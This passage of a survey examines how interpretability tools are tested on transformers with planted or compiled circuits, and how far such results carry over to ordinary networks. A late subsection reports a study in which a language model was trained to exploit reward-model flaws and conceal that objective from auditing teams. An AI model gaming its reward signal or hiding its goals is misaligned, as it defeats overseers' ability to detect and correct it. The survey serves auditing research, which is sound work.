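Another approach is to restrict the network so that its program is easy to read. *Learning Transformer Programs* (Friedman, Wettig and Chen, 2023) trains a modified transformer by gradient descent and then automatically converts it into a discrete, human-readable program. As Huang and colleagues describe it, such transformers use discrete variables and all-or-nothing attention. Each head's output stays separate in the residual stream instead of being added to the rest, so the source of each value remains identifiable in later layers.

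This removes the guesswork from extraction, but only for networks of this design. The design resembles the use of step functions in recurrent networks, which made automata easier to extract.

MIPS, a method by Michaud, Liao and colleagues, also works on recurrent networks. It converts a trained network into a finite-state machine, searches for a short formula that describes the machine, and writes that formula as Python code. MIPS solved 32 of 62 algorithmic tasks, and GPT-4 solved 30. GPT-4 had no network to interpret, so this comparison shows only whether the code performs the task, not whether it describes how the network performed it.

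### Decompiling ordinary transformers

Huang and colleagues decompile small GPT-2-style transformers, which they trained by standard methods, into D-RASP. This language has the same kinds of operations as RASP but uses softmax attention, so it can express graded attention weights.

The method first rewrites the whole network as a program. Each route that information can take through the attention heads becomes a separate variable, expressed where possible in terms of tokens or positions instead of residual stream dimensions. The translation is exact if a fixed linear operation can replace each layer normalisation. The program grows rapidly with depth, from 56 lines for a network with one layer of four heads to 16,201,616 lines for one with four layers of four heads.

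The second stage removes lines that have little effect on the output and tries to replace the remaining tables of numbers with simple operations, such as "select the positions with the same token". When the task was to find the most frequent character, the method reduced both networks to equivalent three-line programs. These programs count each character's occurrences, and the counts directly determine the answer.

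Huang and colleagues call a decompilation successful if the program and the network make the same predictions on at least 90 percent of inputs. An input counts as a match only if the two agree at every position that training covered. This is a form of fidelity, since it compares the program with the network's own answers. Huang and colleagues trained the networks on inputs of up to about 50 tokens and also tested them on inputs of 51 to 150 tokens.

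| Tasks | Network handled longer inputs | Of these, decompiled | Network failed on longer inputs | Of these, decompiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic tasks | 8 | 8 | 3 | 0 |
| Formal languages | 14 | 9 | 3 | 0 |

Some of the programs use familiar methods. One network had learned which brackets may come next in a string with at most four levels of nesting. Its program averages over all the tokens so far to get the shares of start tokens, opening brackets and closing brackets. It allows another opening bracket if

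share of opening − share of closing < 4 × share of start tokens

After two opening brackets and one closing bracket, the left side is 1/4 and the right side is 1, so another opening bracket is allowed. After four opening brackets, both sides are 4/5, so another is not allowed. The start token occurs once, so its share of the tokens lets the network compare counts, much as the extra token does in Tracr's selector_width.

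Tracr's sorting program counts, for each number, how many others are smaller. Huang and colleagues' trained network instead writes the sorted list one number at a time, and its attention favours the smallest number larger than the last one written. The two tasks have different output formats, but the example shows that a planted program need not resemble what training produces.

Huang and colleagues interpret the failures as evidence that networks that cannot handle longer inputs do not contain a short program. The pattern fits that view, but decompilation can also fail because of limitations in the method, which they acknowledge but think is uncommon. They decompiled bracket networks for nesting depths of two, four and twelve and found similar algorithms. Decompilation failed for the depth-three network because they could not replace its layer normalisation, so the failure is weak evidence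 about whether that network uses the same algorithm. Testing the method on a network with a planted short program would help to separate the two explanations, because researchers would know that the program exists.

### Language models and agents as interpreters

General-purpose language models can also attempt this without training on a particular compiler's output, as in the Breakout experiment by Goworek and colleagues. However, that network had a clear design because a language model had written its weights.

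Agents can also run experiments before giving an explanation. MIT's *AI agents help explain other AI systems* describes FIND, a benchmark of functions built to imitate components of trained networks. Language-model agents investigate each function and describe its behaviour. They could infer the general structure of functions but were often weak on local details. Each planted mechanism in FIND is a single function, so an agent does not have to find the relevant components or work out how they fit together. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* adds labels to InterpBench circuits, which allows a test closer to a whole network because an agent must explain components that work together.

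### Scoring a recovered program

The strictest way to score a recovered program is to require that its text match the original exactly. This is too strict, because different programs can compile to the same weights, and no decompiler could then determine which one the researcher wrote. In one of Thurnherr and Riesen's examples, the original and recovered programs differ only on negative numbers, where one removes the minus sign and the other returns 0. The variable is a count, which is never negative, so the difference has no effect.

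Comparing outputs avoids this problem. For a small model, the comparison can cover every input. An alphabet of four letters, for example, gives only 1,364 inputs of one to five letters. But two programs with identical outputs can use different algorithms. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) wrote six RASP programs that check whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sort the list first, and two look for duplicates by counting. They made 100 transformers for each program with a technique from Gupta and colleagues, and all 600 were at least 96 percent accurate.

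Interventions can tell such algorithms apart. Take a simplified version with three numbers, the base input 1, 1, 3 and the source input 2, 2, 3. The correct answer is "no" for both. Now copy the intermediate value at the second position from the source to the base:

| Algorithm | Base values | Source values | After the swap | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sort, then compare with 1, 2, 3 | 1, 1, 3 | 2, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 3 | yes |
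| Count how often each number occurs | 2, 2, 1 | 2, 2, 1 | 2, 2, 1 | no |

If the network answers "yes" after the matching swap, the counting program is wrong, even if its outputs are correct on every ordinary input.

Sun and Toneva propose a score for comparing the algorithms of two networks without a description of either algorithm. They create variants of each network by changing components outside its circuit, then test whether a network's activations resemble those of its own variants more than those of the other network. If both use the same algorithm, there should be no consistent difference. On a scale from 0 to 1, different sorting programs averaged 0.43 with each other and 0.01 with the counting programs. A researcher could compile a recovered program and use the score to compare it with the original network. But the score measures similarity between activations, so it is less direct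 than checking the effect of a swap.

An intervention test also needs a map from the program's variables to the network's components. Huang and colleagues' method can provide much of this map because it derives the program from particular heads and layers. A trained decompiler returns only the program, so the researcher must match its variables to components afterwards. For a Tracr model, the compiler's labels show which components hold the original program's variables, but a recovered program may use different variables.

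## When more than one circuit fits the planted model

Scoring a tool against a planted circuit assumes that circuit is the only right answer. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) object in *All Circuits Lead to Rome* that a network may support several accounts of the same behaviour, and they name Tracr-based tests and InterpBench as benchmarks that assume there is only one. If they are right, a tool could find a working circuit and still lose points because it isn't the planted one.

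Their main evidence comes from GPT-2 on IOI, where the model must choose between two names. They searched for a small set of edges that does the task with all other edges set to zero, then searched again with a penalty for reusing edges from the first set. The two sets had 1,158 and 1,289 edges, and with either one, the model chose the right name every time. The sets shared only 96 edges, or 4.1 percent of the 2,351 in the two sets combined. Random sets of these sizes would share about 46.

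The test was lenient, because a set of edges only had to score the right name above the wrong one. Chen, Jin and colleagues argue that each edge adds roughly a fixed amount to the output, and that there are so many possible sets that very different ones add up to nearly the same total. Small differences in the total do not change which name scores higher. They also ran a different search method, edge pruning, with two goals. The smallest overlap between two runs was 6 percent when circuits only had to choose the right name, and 34 percent when they had to match GPT-2's probabilities for every word in its vocabulary, so the stricter goal left less room for rival circuits but did not rule them out.

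### Two formulas for "exactly one"

A network that answers "yes" when exactly one of a and b is true could implement different programs. One program computes "a or b" and "a and b", and answers "yes" if the first is true and the second is false. Another computes "a without b" and "b without a", and answers "yes" if either is true.

| a | b | a or b | a and b | a without b | b without a | Answer |
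|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | no |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | yes |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | yes |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | no |

The programs agree on all four inputs, so comparing outputs cannot distinguish them, but an interchange intervention can. Suppose the base input is a = 1, b = 0 and the source input is a = 0, b = 1, and we copy the first intermediate value from source to base. In the first program this value is "a or b", which is true for both inputs, so the answer stays "yes". In the second it is "a without b", which changes from true to false, so the answer becomes "no".

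Interventions cannot distinguish every pair of formulas. A third program answers "yes" unless "a and b" or "neither a nor b" is true. "Neither a nor b" is true exactly when "a or b" is false, so a unit that encodes one also encodes the other, and every swap has the same result in the first and third programs. The two programs describe the same mechanism with true and false reversed in one label, so a fair score would accept both.

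### Two components with the same signal

Conmy and colleagues had already shown with their "or" model that ACDC can miss half of such a mechanism. In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) ran three discovery methods on a similar model, in which two attention heads each output 1 and an MLP turns their sum x into 1 − max(0, 1 − x). ACDC again found one head. Edge pruning also found one, and which one depended on the mask's starting values. EAP found neither because it uses gradients, and the gradient is zero when both heads are on (x = 2, where the function is flat).

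All three methods found both heads when the researchers reversed the test, starting from the corrupted run, in which both heads are off, and restoring one head at a time. Restoring either head raises the output from 0 to 1. This test has the opposite weakness, because it can miss components that only work together. The table shows the MLP's output in three versions of the model. In the "sum" version, the heads output 1 and 1.5.

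| How the heads combine | Both on | One on | None on | Removing one head | Restoring one head |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "or" | 1 | 1 | 0 | no effect | effect |
| "and" | 1 | 0 | 0 | effect | no effect |
| sum | 2.5 | 1 or 1.5 | 0 | effect | effect |

Running both tests therefore helps show how components combine. When Chen, Yang and colleagues applied them to the IOI task in GPT-2, the edges they classified as alternatives almost always came from heads with the same known function. The classification works only if the two searches return about the same number of edges. Otherwise, some edges whose effects add up are mistaken for "and" or "or" edges.

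If the key lists both heads, a tool that reports only one has a recall of 50 percent. If the key lists only one, a tool that reports the other has a precision and recall of zero, even though its circuit works equally well.

### Counting every account of a small network

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) counts how many accounts pass the usual tests in networks small enough to search exhaustively. The main example is a network with two inputs, two hidden layers of three units each and one output, trained on the "exactly one" task.

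They first ran every possible subnetwork by itself, and 85 of them did the task perfectly. For each of these circuits, they looked for ways to label every unit as a logic gate, such as "and" or "or", so that each label fitted its unit's activations. They found an average of 536 labellings per circuit, or 45,543 in total.

They also worked in the other direction, starting with a formula and searching the network for units that respond to every interchange intervention exactly as the formula's intermediate values do. With only two candidate formulas, they found 159 ways to place the formulas' intermediate values in the same network.

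A second network trained on the same task contained 59 perfect circuits, with 114,230 labellings. Of all 56 formulas tested for the task, up to a fixed depth, only four passed, with 12 placements in total. The labellings only had to fit activations on ordinary inputs, whereas the placements had to predict the results of interventions, which probably explains much of the difference between 114,230 and 12.

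Even 12 is too high, because the four formulas form two pairs, and those in each pair occupy the same units and differ only in swapping true and false. Counting each pair once leaves six placements. These six differ in substance, either in which units they assign to "a or b" or in whether the network checks it a second time.

Larger networks had more rival accounts. As Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two units to five, the median number of labelled circuits rose from 38 to 910,000 and the median number of placements from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2 percent of the networks had exactly one placement, and none had exactly one labelled circuit. Training a network on more logic gates at once, up to about four, reduced the number of accounts. In a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, the last layers alone contained 3,209 perfect circuits.

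In these experiments, choosing the smallest circuit still left more than one explanation. Méloux and colleagues also consider whether an explanation needs to be unique, since one that predicts and controls a network may be useful even if others do so too. They trained all these networks only on correct answers, without planting a mechanism, so their counts are of explanations that fit ordinarily trained networks. A planted model may have far fewer explanations that fit.

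### Runs that disagree

A tool can also return different circuits because its estimates are noisy. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured this in GPT-2 and two one-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.2. For each of three tasks, they drew 100 new datasets by sampling the original examples with replacement and ran EAP-IG on each. They compared circuits by the Jaccard index, the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number that appear in at least one of the two. The average was 0.561, which for two circuits of 100 edges each would mean about 72 shared edges. The average was 0.790 with newly generated examples and 0.799 with reworded prompts.

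Some of this variation comes from the networks themselves. When the researchers calculated the exact effect of each edge in GPT-2 on single inputs, the standard deviation was often close to half the mean. With EAP's estimates, it often exceeded the mean.

The method's settings also mattered. On the later-year task, seven variants of EAP found circuits of 10 to 33 edges in the instruction-tuned Llama model. Six of these circuits disagreed with the full network on only about 20 percent of inputs, yet one of the six had an overlap of 0.086 with the most typical circuit. Differences in size explain part of this low overlap, since a 10-edge circuit can have an overlap of at most 0.36 with a 28-edge one. On IOI, the seven circuits had 3 to 12 edges and disagreed with the network on at least 69 percent of inputs. These searches failed, so the differences between their circuits are not evidence that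 the network has several valid circuits.

The circuit ACDC finds also depends on the order in which it visits the heads within a layer, although those heads have no natural order. When Chen, Jin and colleagues varied this order on IOI, the circuits had 353 edges on average, but only 174 edges appeared in every run.

Méloux and colleagues distinguish this instability, which more data or better estimates can reduce, from non-identifiability, where even unlimited data could not single out one circuit. It is hard to tell which of the two causes a disagreement between runs on an ordinary network, but if only the planted circuit works in a planted model, any disagreement is an error of the method. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average overlap is above 0.8 across at least 100 resampled datasets.

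### Measuring the overlap between two circuits

Overlap figures depend heavily on how researchers calculate them. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, trained transformers to predict the next step of short proofs in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. They knew the rules each task required but did not plant a circuit. Four tasks need a single rule, such as proving "p and q" from proofs of p and of q. Five require combining rules, such as proving "(p and q) or r" without a proof of r. The rules stay fixed while names and irrelevant premises vary, so a difference between two circuits cannot come from a change in the task.

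Sheng and Fu compared an ordinary network with one in which training held 75 percent of the weights at zero. They took the ten attention heads with the most selected connections from each network. On examples that both networks solved, the average overlap was 0.666, or about eight shared heads out of ten. But many heads had equal scores, and the software broke ties by list position, which favours the same positions in both networks. When the researchers broke ties at random, without changing the circuits or scores, the overlap fell to 0.028.

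When groups of similar connections were compared instead of heads, the overlap was 0.163, close to the 0.155 expected from random selection weighted by score. Two circuits extracted from the same network had an overlap of 0.78 to 0.80, but random selection gave 0.75 to 0.77 for the sparse network. An overlap figure is hard to interpret without such a baseline.

Circuit size was more reproducible. The researchers extracted three kinds of graph, from a compact core to a broader graph that includes the surrounding connections. For each kind, ranking the training conditions by circuit size gave the same order across extractions. Sheng and Fu point out that this agreement does not show that the extractions recovered the same components.

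An intervention on the sparse network gave clearer evidence. Ablating the components that appeared in a combined task's circuit but in none of the circuits for its single rules lowered accuracy on the combined tasks from at least 97.5 percent to between 29.5 and 94.0 percent. Accuracy on the matching single-rule tasks stayed above 99 percent.

Separately trained networks may solve a task differently, so the low overlap between the two networks does not show that either has several circuits. But the lesson about ties does apply to planted tests. In the "or" model, EAP gives both heads a score of zero, the same as an idle component. If a tool can keep only a fixed number of edges, the order in which the software lists them could determine whether the tool finds the planted heads. Sheng and Fu recommend that researchers state their tie-breaking rule, random baseline, kind of graph and extraction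 threshold.

### What the builder of a planted model can rule out

Fewer rival explanations can fit a planted model than can fit GPT-2. In a Tracr model, the builder knows every weight, and components outside the program output only zeros, so a rival circuit can't arise from many small contributions that add up in different ways, as Chen, Jin and colleagues describe for GPT-2. Two components carry the same signal only if the program computes it twice. More than one explanation can still fit, because different programs can compile to the same weights and the edges a circuit needs can depend on the kind of ablation.

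SIIT, the method behind InterpBench, penalises many competing circuits during training. Suppose the planted head A computes a true-or-false value, and a spare head B learns to compute it too, so that later layers respond if either head is on. The interchange loss swaps A alone. When the value is true on the base input and false on the source input, this swap changes the program's output but not the network's, because B is still on, and the loss penalises the mismatch. The strictness loss swaps B alone. When the value is false on the base input and true on the source input, B switches on a signal that should be off, which makes the output wrong. Méloux and colleagues trained their networks without these penalties.

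These penalties apply only to whole heads and MLPs, so a planted MLP that computes "exactly one of a and b" could use either formula from the truth table. Swapping the MLP's entire output would give the same result with either formula.

The penalties also apply only to the task's inputs. Gupta and colleagues note that the strictness loss makes components outside the circuit constant on these inputs, but not necessarily on others. Suppose the "exactly one" task never includes a case where a and b are both true. The unit for "a and b" is then always off, and no swap between two of the task's inputs can change it. Circuits with and without this unit both pass every test, as would a network that computes only "a or b".

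Even within these limits, zero ablation and joint ablation show that some InterpBench models depend on components outside the planted circuit. Tan and colleagues write that they know of no established way to obtain unique or provably correct circuits for real-world transformers, and they treat InterpBench circuits as known by construction. But the construction only determines which circuit the model is trained to implement, so the finished model must be tested to find out whether other circuits also work.

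An evaluator cannot try every circuit, because a graph with 262 edges, the median in the test by Tan and colleagues, has more than 10⁷⁸ subsets of edges. The evaluator could instead use the overlap penalty in *All Circuits Lead to Rome* to search a planted model for a circuit that avoids the planted edges. If such a circuit passes the same intervention tests, the answer key is incomplete. If the search finds none, that supports the key but does not prove that no other circuit fits.

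### Which mismatches are errors

An evaluator can check a mismatch with the key before counting it as an error.

| Mismatch | Check | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The tool adds a component | Swap it alone and in groups with other outside components | An error if the output never changes; otherwise the key may be incomplete |
| The tool omits a component | Remove it from a normal run and restore it in a corrupted one | An error if either step changes the output |
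| The tool reports one of two alternatives | Remove each alone, then both together | An error if the tool claims to give the whole mechanism, but not if it claims only a circuit that can do the task |
| The tool gives a different formula | Find a swap for which the two formulas predict different outputs | An error if the network follows only the key's prediction; not an error if no such swap exists |
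| The tool gives more detail than the key | Swap the smaller parts | Neither right nor wrong until someone makes this check |

The evaluator has to choose the ablation and the set of inputs before running the tool. If a mismatch between the tool's circuit and the answer key disappears under another ablation, the two rest on different definitions of a circuit, and neither description of the network is wrong.

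Suppose a key lists heads A and C, and a tool reports B and C. Under strict scoring, the tool's precision and recall are both 50 percent. If the checks show that A and B are alternatives, and the tool is meant to find only a working circuit, the evaluator can accept either head for the same entry, which raises both figures to 100 percent. If the tool is meant to find the whole mechanism, it should report all three heads, so its precision is 100 percent and its recall is 67 percent. The evaluator should publish the strict score beside the corrected one and check the mismatches of every tool in the comparison, because checking only one tool's mismatches could raise that tool's score alone.

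## Whether results on planted models carry over to ordinary trained networks

Researchers test tools on planted models because they want to use the same tools on networks whose mechanisms nobody knows. They might infer from a tool's failure on a planted model that it will also fail on an ordinary trained network, or from its success that they can trust it on other networks.

The two groups that built the main test beds treat failure on planted models as a reason to distrust a tool on ordinary trained networks, but neither claims that success carries over. Lindner and colleagues call evaluations on compiled models "a minimum bar rather than a full validation". Gupta and colleagues describe InterpBench as a worst-case analysis and write that tools that cannot find accurate circuits there will not give faithful results in leading language models. Both groups warn that results on their models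 may not match results on larger ones.

### When a failure carries over

If a planted model is at least as easy as an ordinary network in every respect that affects the tool, we can infer from the tool's failure on the planted model that it will also fail on the ordinary network. A smaller, tidier planted model may not meet this condition, because the tool may depend on something that only ordinary networks have. Lindner and colleagues acknowledge this possibility.

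A tool can fail on a planted model for reasons that don't apply to an ordinary trained network. The discovery method by O'Neill and Bui, for example, needs inputs that leave the circuit inactive. Many inputs do this in GPT-2, but none do in an unmodified Tracr model, so the method would fail on the Tracr model whether or not it works on GPT-2.

Edge attribution patching (EAP) is a less clear-cut case. The poor scores that Gupta and colleagues reported for plain EAP pointed to a real weakness but exaggerated it. By the worst-case argument, those scores meant that EAP would be unreliable on language models too, but there it was worse than EAP-IG on only some tasks. The small gradients of SIIT models may have lowered its original scores, and it did much better when Tan and colleagues reran the comparison.

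Compiled transformers are the most artificial models, but their circuits are not always the easiest to find. Gupta and colleagues ran ACDC on compiled transformers and on SIIT transformers trained for the same tasks. As expected, ACDC usually found the circuit more easily in the compiled version, but in five cases its edge AUROC was higher on the SIIT version, although the compiled model has far simpler weights.

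When a tool fails on a planted model, a researcher can look for the cause by changing one suspect property of the model and running the tool again. If the tool works when the gradients are larger, for example, small gradients probably caused the failure, and it may not occur in networks without them. A failure that persists across several ways of planting the same mechanism is much stronger evidence against the tool.

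### What a success leaves open

We can infer from a tool's success on a planted model that it will work on an ordinary network only if the planted model is at least as hard to interpret in every respect that matters, and no existing planted model is close to meeting this condition.

| Property | Tracr model | InterpBench model | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | one | one | many |
| Features | few | few | very many |
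| Storage of features | separate dimensions | learned, but too few features to show superposition | probably overlapping |
| Weights | mostly zero | mostly nonzero | mostly nonzero |
| Components outside the circuit | output zeros | nearly irrelevant one at a time | busy with other tasks |

Properties of planted models could help a tool without anyone noticing. A tool might find the circuit in a Tracr model only because everything else in the model is zero. MofN, the rule extractor for KBANN, had a similar advantage because it needed networks that began as rules.

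Lindner and colleagues add that compiled models are more likely to match how researchers already think about transformers. People who write a RASP program divide the task into steps that seem natural to a person, and they may have designed their interpretability tool to look for similar steps. Training can produce a different method. For example, Huang and colleagues found that a trained network sorted lists by repeatedly choosing the next-smallest number.

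Gupta and colleagues showed how large the gap in difficulty can be by comparing the planted model for indirect object identification (IOI) with the circuit that researchers identified by hand for the same task in GPT-2 Small. For each component, they measured how often replacing its activation with the one from another input changed the answer.

| Model | Median component in the circuit | Median component outside it |
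|---|---|---|
| Planted IOI model | 99% | 0% |
| GPT-2 Small | 1.4% | 0.8% |

In the planted model, no component outside the circuit changed more than 0.1 percent of the answers, and none inside it changed fewer than 48 percent. A tool could separate the two groups with almost any threshold. In GPT-2, some components outside the circuit had larger effects than some inside it, so no threshold would work. (The GPT-2 figures leave out the first MLP layer, whose place in the circuit is unclear.)

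A tool also needs more data on an ordinary trained network than on the planted model. Suppose a tool counts changed answers and must distinguish a component that changes 1.4 percent of answers from one that changes 0.8 percent. It needs about 2,400 inputs per component for that difference to equal two standard errors. In the planted model, a handful of inputs is enough. Methods such as ACDC measure smaller changes in the output and so need fewer inputs, but their signal is also weaker in the ordinary network.

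Part of the contrast has other causes. The planted model assigns a whole layer to each step of its circuit, whereas GPT-2's circuit consists of single heads, several of which do the same job. The hand-made circuit may also contain mistakes. Even so, the planted model doesn't test a tool on effects as weak and widely spread as those in GPT-2, even if the tool scores perfectly.

### How realistic InterpBench models are

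SIIT was meant to narrow the gap between planted models and ordinary trained networks. As evidence that it does, Gupta and colleagues report that the weights of SIIT models are distributed much like those of an ordinary transformer, and that ACDC behaves similarly on both.

The comparison of weights covers one matrix, the output matrix of the first MLP layer, on one task. It uses histograms, which record how many weights have each size but not where they are. Shuffling all the numbers in a trained matrix would leave the histogram unchanged but almost certainly destroy the mechanism. The result is good evidence against the worry that a tool could succeed just by noticing which weights are zero, but it provides little evidence about whether SIIT arranges a mechanism the way ordinary training would.

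The evidence from ACDC is more relevant. As its threshold changes, the accuracy of SIIT models after ablation follows that of ordinary models more closely than the accuracy of compiled models does. The correlation with ordinary models was consistently higher for SIIT models across a set of 11 tasks and in the five-task average.

Two models' accuracies can be highly correlated without being similar. If one model's accuracy at three thresholds is 90, 60 and 30 percent and another's is 45, 30 and 15 percent, the correlation is 1. A separate comparison on the 16 main tasks partly addresses this concern, because accuracy averaged over thresholds was also most similar between the SIIT and ordinary models. Neither comparison can show whether ACDC chose the right components in the ordinary models, since nobody knows their circuits.

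The SIIT models in the correlation test also differ from most of those in InterpBench, which have extra attention heads that give a tool more chances to make mistakes. Gupta and colleagues gave the test's SIIT models the same architecture as the compiled models and matched each component to its counterpart, to keep the number of connections equal. The ordinary models in the test were small transformers trained on the same single tasks, so the evidence supports the claim that SIIT models are realistic for their size. The evidence does not cover gradients, overlapping features or the presence of other tasks.

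A direct test of whether results carry over would be to rank many tools on planted models and on ordinary ones, then check whether the rankings agree. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark lists both kinds of score for the same methods, but it has only one planted model, which is too few for this comparison.

### The microprocessor study

Neuroscientists have debated the same inferences since *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) applied the field's standard methods to a computer chip, the MOS 6502. This chip was the processor of the Apple I and the Commodore 64, and the Atari video game console used a nearly identical version. Other researchers had photographed its circuits under a microscope and built a simulation that reproduces the state of each of its 3,510 transistors. Jonas and Kording treated three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and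 Pitfall, as the chip's behaviours, and asked whether the methods would lead to the kind of explanation that engineering students learn.

| Method | Result | What the chip's design shows |
|---|---|---|
| Disable one transistor at a time | 186 transistors were necessary for exactly one of the games | They carry out simple functions, such as parts of an addition, and do not belong to any game |
| Relate each transistor's switching to the picture | Some transistors responded strongly to the brightness of the last pixel | None of the five examples shown was directly related to that brightness |
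| Test whether activity in one region predicts later activity in another (Granger causality) | Registers influenced the accumulator, but in Pitfall the accumulator did not influence the registers | The influence runs in both directions |
| Summarise all activity in six components | Some components followed the clock and the signal for reading or writing memory | These signals are real, but explain little about how the chip computes |

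In AI interpretability terms, disabling a transistor is a form of ablation that forces a component to a fixed value, and relating activity to brightness resembles probing. The measurements were sound in both cases. Donkey Kong does not start without certain transistors, but it would be wrong to call one of them a "Donkey Kong transistor".

Jonas and Kording conclude that the methods find interesting structure but do not produce a meaningful understanding of the chip, and that more data would not help. They then use a version of the minimum-bar argument, asking how methods that fail on a simple processor could be expected to work on the brain. According to *Could a neuroscientist understand a computer?* (2017), *The Economist* was harsher, announcing on its cover that neuroscience's toolkit was faulty.

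*Predictive coding and stochastic resonance as fundamental principles of auditory perception* (2022) notes the obvious objection that the brain is not a computer. Jonas and Kording agree that generalising requires care, but argue that many of the differences make the chip easier to analyse. It has a single type of transistor, no randomness and far fewer parts, and an experimenter can manipulate all of them. But a method that looks for gradual contributions from many similar cells could still suit a brain better than a chip. A typical neuron has thousands of times as many inputs as a transistor, and most animals can lose a single neuron without visible harm, whereas 1,560 of the chip's transistors were each necessary for all three games.

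Lindsay (2022) argues in *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks* that a test system need not work like the brain, but it must not violate the assumptions built into the tool. Lindsay prefers artificial neural networks to a microprocessor because their units, like simplified neurons, add up weighted inputs and transform the sum. Jonas and Kording recommend test systems that break many of the same assumptions as the brain does. A test system can meet both requirements if it satisfies the assumptions that hold in the real target and breaks those that do not. By this standard, an InterpBench transformer is a better stand-in for a language model than a microprocessor is for a brain, because it has the same kinds of components as a language model.

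The experiments on the chip were also unusually coarse. The simulation covered only the first ten seconds of each game, and a transistor counted as necessary if disabling it stopped the game from drawing its first picture. Even those ten seconds involve many different computations. Jonas and Kording say that disabling transistors would have been far more informative if they could also have controlled exactly which code the chip was running. Interchange interventions give researchers some of this control, because they can choose two inputs that differ in only one variable of the program.

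Another reading is that the fault lies in the conclusions researchers draw from a method. *Neurophysiology practice and the complexity of sensory cortex* treats the study as an example of overgeneralisation, in which scientists observe a component's responses under a few conditions and describe them as its general function. Researchers could make the same mistake with a circuit they have tested on only one sentence template.

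*The Giant Hippocampus* (2026) argues that attention maps, probes and activation patching repeat the error of the chip study by mapping correlations in AI systems without a prior theory of what their parts do. This criticism is too strong for activation patching, which changes a component and measures the effect. Tests on planted transformers also provide more direct evidence about these tools than tests on a chip, and the better methods have had at least partial success on them. The criticism applies better to interpreting a circuit after it has been found, because identifying the right circuit does not show what its components compute.

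### Algorithms inside a pretrained language model

Planting a mechanism in a pretrained language model removes one large difference between the test network and ordinary trained networks, because the rest of the test network is a real language model. *Tracr-Injection* planted bracket, counting and addition algorithms in GPT-2-large, and the model kept its general abilities. Its perplexity on Shakespeare, a measure of how badly it predicts text, was 569.7 before the change and between 569.9 and 572.4 afterwards.

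The training aligned GPT-2's residual stream with that of a compiled transformer and made the later layers depend on the planted variables. At the last aligned layer, it kept the part of the activation that held these variables and replaced the rest with the corresponding part from another example, much as in resample ablation. After training, a fixed linear map translates GPT-2's activations into the program's variables. For example, given the string "[(])", a researcher can read off how many opening brackets of each kind the model has counted at every position.

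This gives an answer key for variables in the residual stream, but it does not identify which attention heads or MLP layers compute them, because the training compared only the stream after each layer. Researchers could use the key to test probes, but testing circuit discovery would require locating the components first. *Tracr-Injection* proposes its models as a benchmark for such tools but does not run any on them.

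The planted program also describes the model's behaviour less well on unfamiliar inputs. The table compares the model's accuracy on some of these inputs with that of a model given ordinary fine-tuning on the same tasks.

| Input | Can the compiled program handle it? | Planted model | Ordinary fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brackets with the last one missing | yes | 96.6% | 75.3% |
| Brackets of a fourth kind | no | 99.1% | 84.3% |
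| Counting when every letter is "x" | yes | 21.9% | 33.3% |
| Sums with repeated carrying, such as 299 + 1 | yes | 47.8% | 49.1% |
| Sums of four-digit numbers | no | 0.9% | 6.6% |

A model that ran its program faithfully would score close to 100 percent wherever the second column is "yes". The counting and addition models score far below that. The bracket model does much better, although every string in its first test is unbalanced, so a network that always answered "no" would have scored 100 percent. It also succeeds with a fourth kind of bracket, which its program does not cover. On such inputs, a tool's description of the model could be correct and still not match the program.

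GPT-2 may also have had relevant mechanisms of its own. Before the training it scored 0.0 percent on brackets, while guessing between "yes" and "no" would score about 50 percent. This means GPT-2 did not answer in the required form, so the score doesn't show what it could already compute. Ordinary fine-tuning reached between 99.7 and 100 percent on inputs like those in training, so the network can also learn these tasks without the planted variables.

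### Hidden objectives and the traces of fine-tuning

Other researchers train a behaviour or goal into a model without specifying the mechanism that produces it. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a language model to exploit known flaws in the reward models that score answers during training, and to conceal this objective. Four teams that did not know the objective then audited the model. Three found it, using methods that included sparse autoencoders, questioning the model and searching its training data. The fourth team could only query the model and did not find the objective.

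Unlike circuit benchmarks, this exercise can test whether tools help people discover a problem when they do not know what to look for. But the answer key contains only the objective, so it cannot show whether a team's account of the internal mechanism was right. A team can also find the answer in the training data without understanding the network at all.

Behaviours planted by fine-tuning may be too easy to find. In 2025, Julian Minder and colleagues compared models before and after fine-tuning on a narrow subject, and found differences in the activations on the first few tokens of unrelated text. When they added these differences to the model's activations as it generated text, the output resembled the fine-tuning data. A tool could therefore identify the subject of the fine-tuning from this trace, even on inputs unrelated to the planted behaviour. A model that acquired the same behaviour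 during broad training might have no such trace.

The traces became much weaker when the researchers mixed ordinary text into the fine-tuning data, so planting does not inevitably produce them. *Tracr-Injection* used equal numbers of task examples and ordinary text examples and penalised changes on the ordinary text, which may have a similar effect, but the paper does not report testing for traces. A simple control for any planted behaviour is to fine-tune a second model on the same subject without the behaviour. If a tool gives the same report for both models, the tool has detected the subject rather than the behaviour.

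### Artificial features for sparse autoencoders

Sparse autoencoders need a different kind of test, because they are used to find features rather than circuits. Gupta and colleagues note that a network with a known circuit could in principle provide one, since an autoencoder should recover the values that the circuit computes. They did not try it because their models perform one task each and have too few features to store them in overlapping directions. An autoencoder is meant to separate overlapping features, so success or failure on these models would have been hard to interpret.

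Researchers can instead generate artificial activity from features that they choose, as Korznikov and colleagues did. Their autoencoders missed most of the features. This is fairly strong evidence that autoencoders would also miss features in ordinary trained networks, because the data were sums of a few active features, which is exactly the structure that autoencoders assume. The failure could still depend on details such as how much more often some features occurred than others, and these would have to resemble real activity for the result to carry over.

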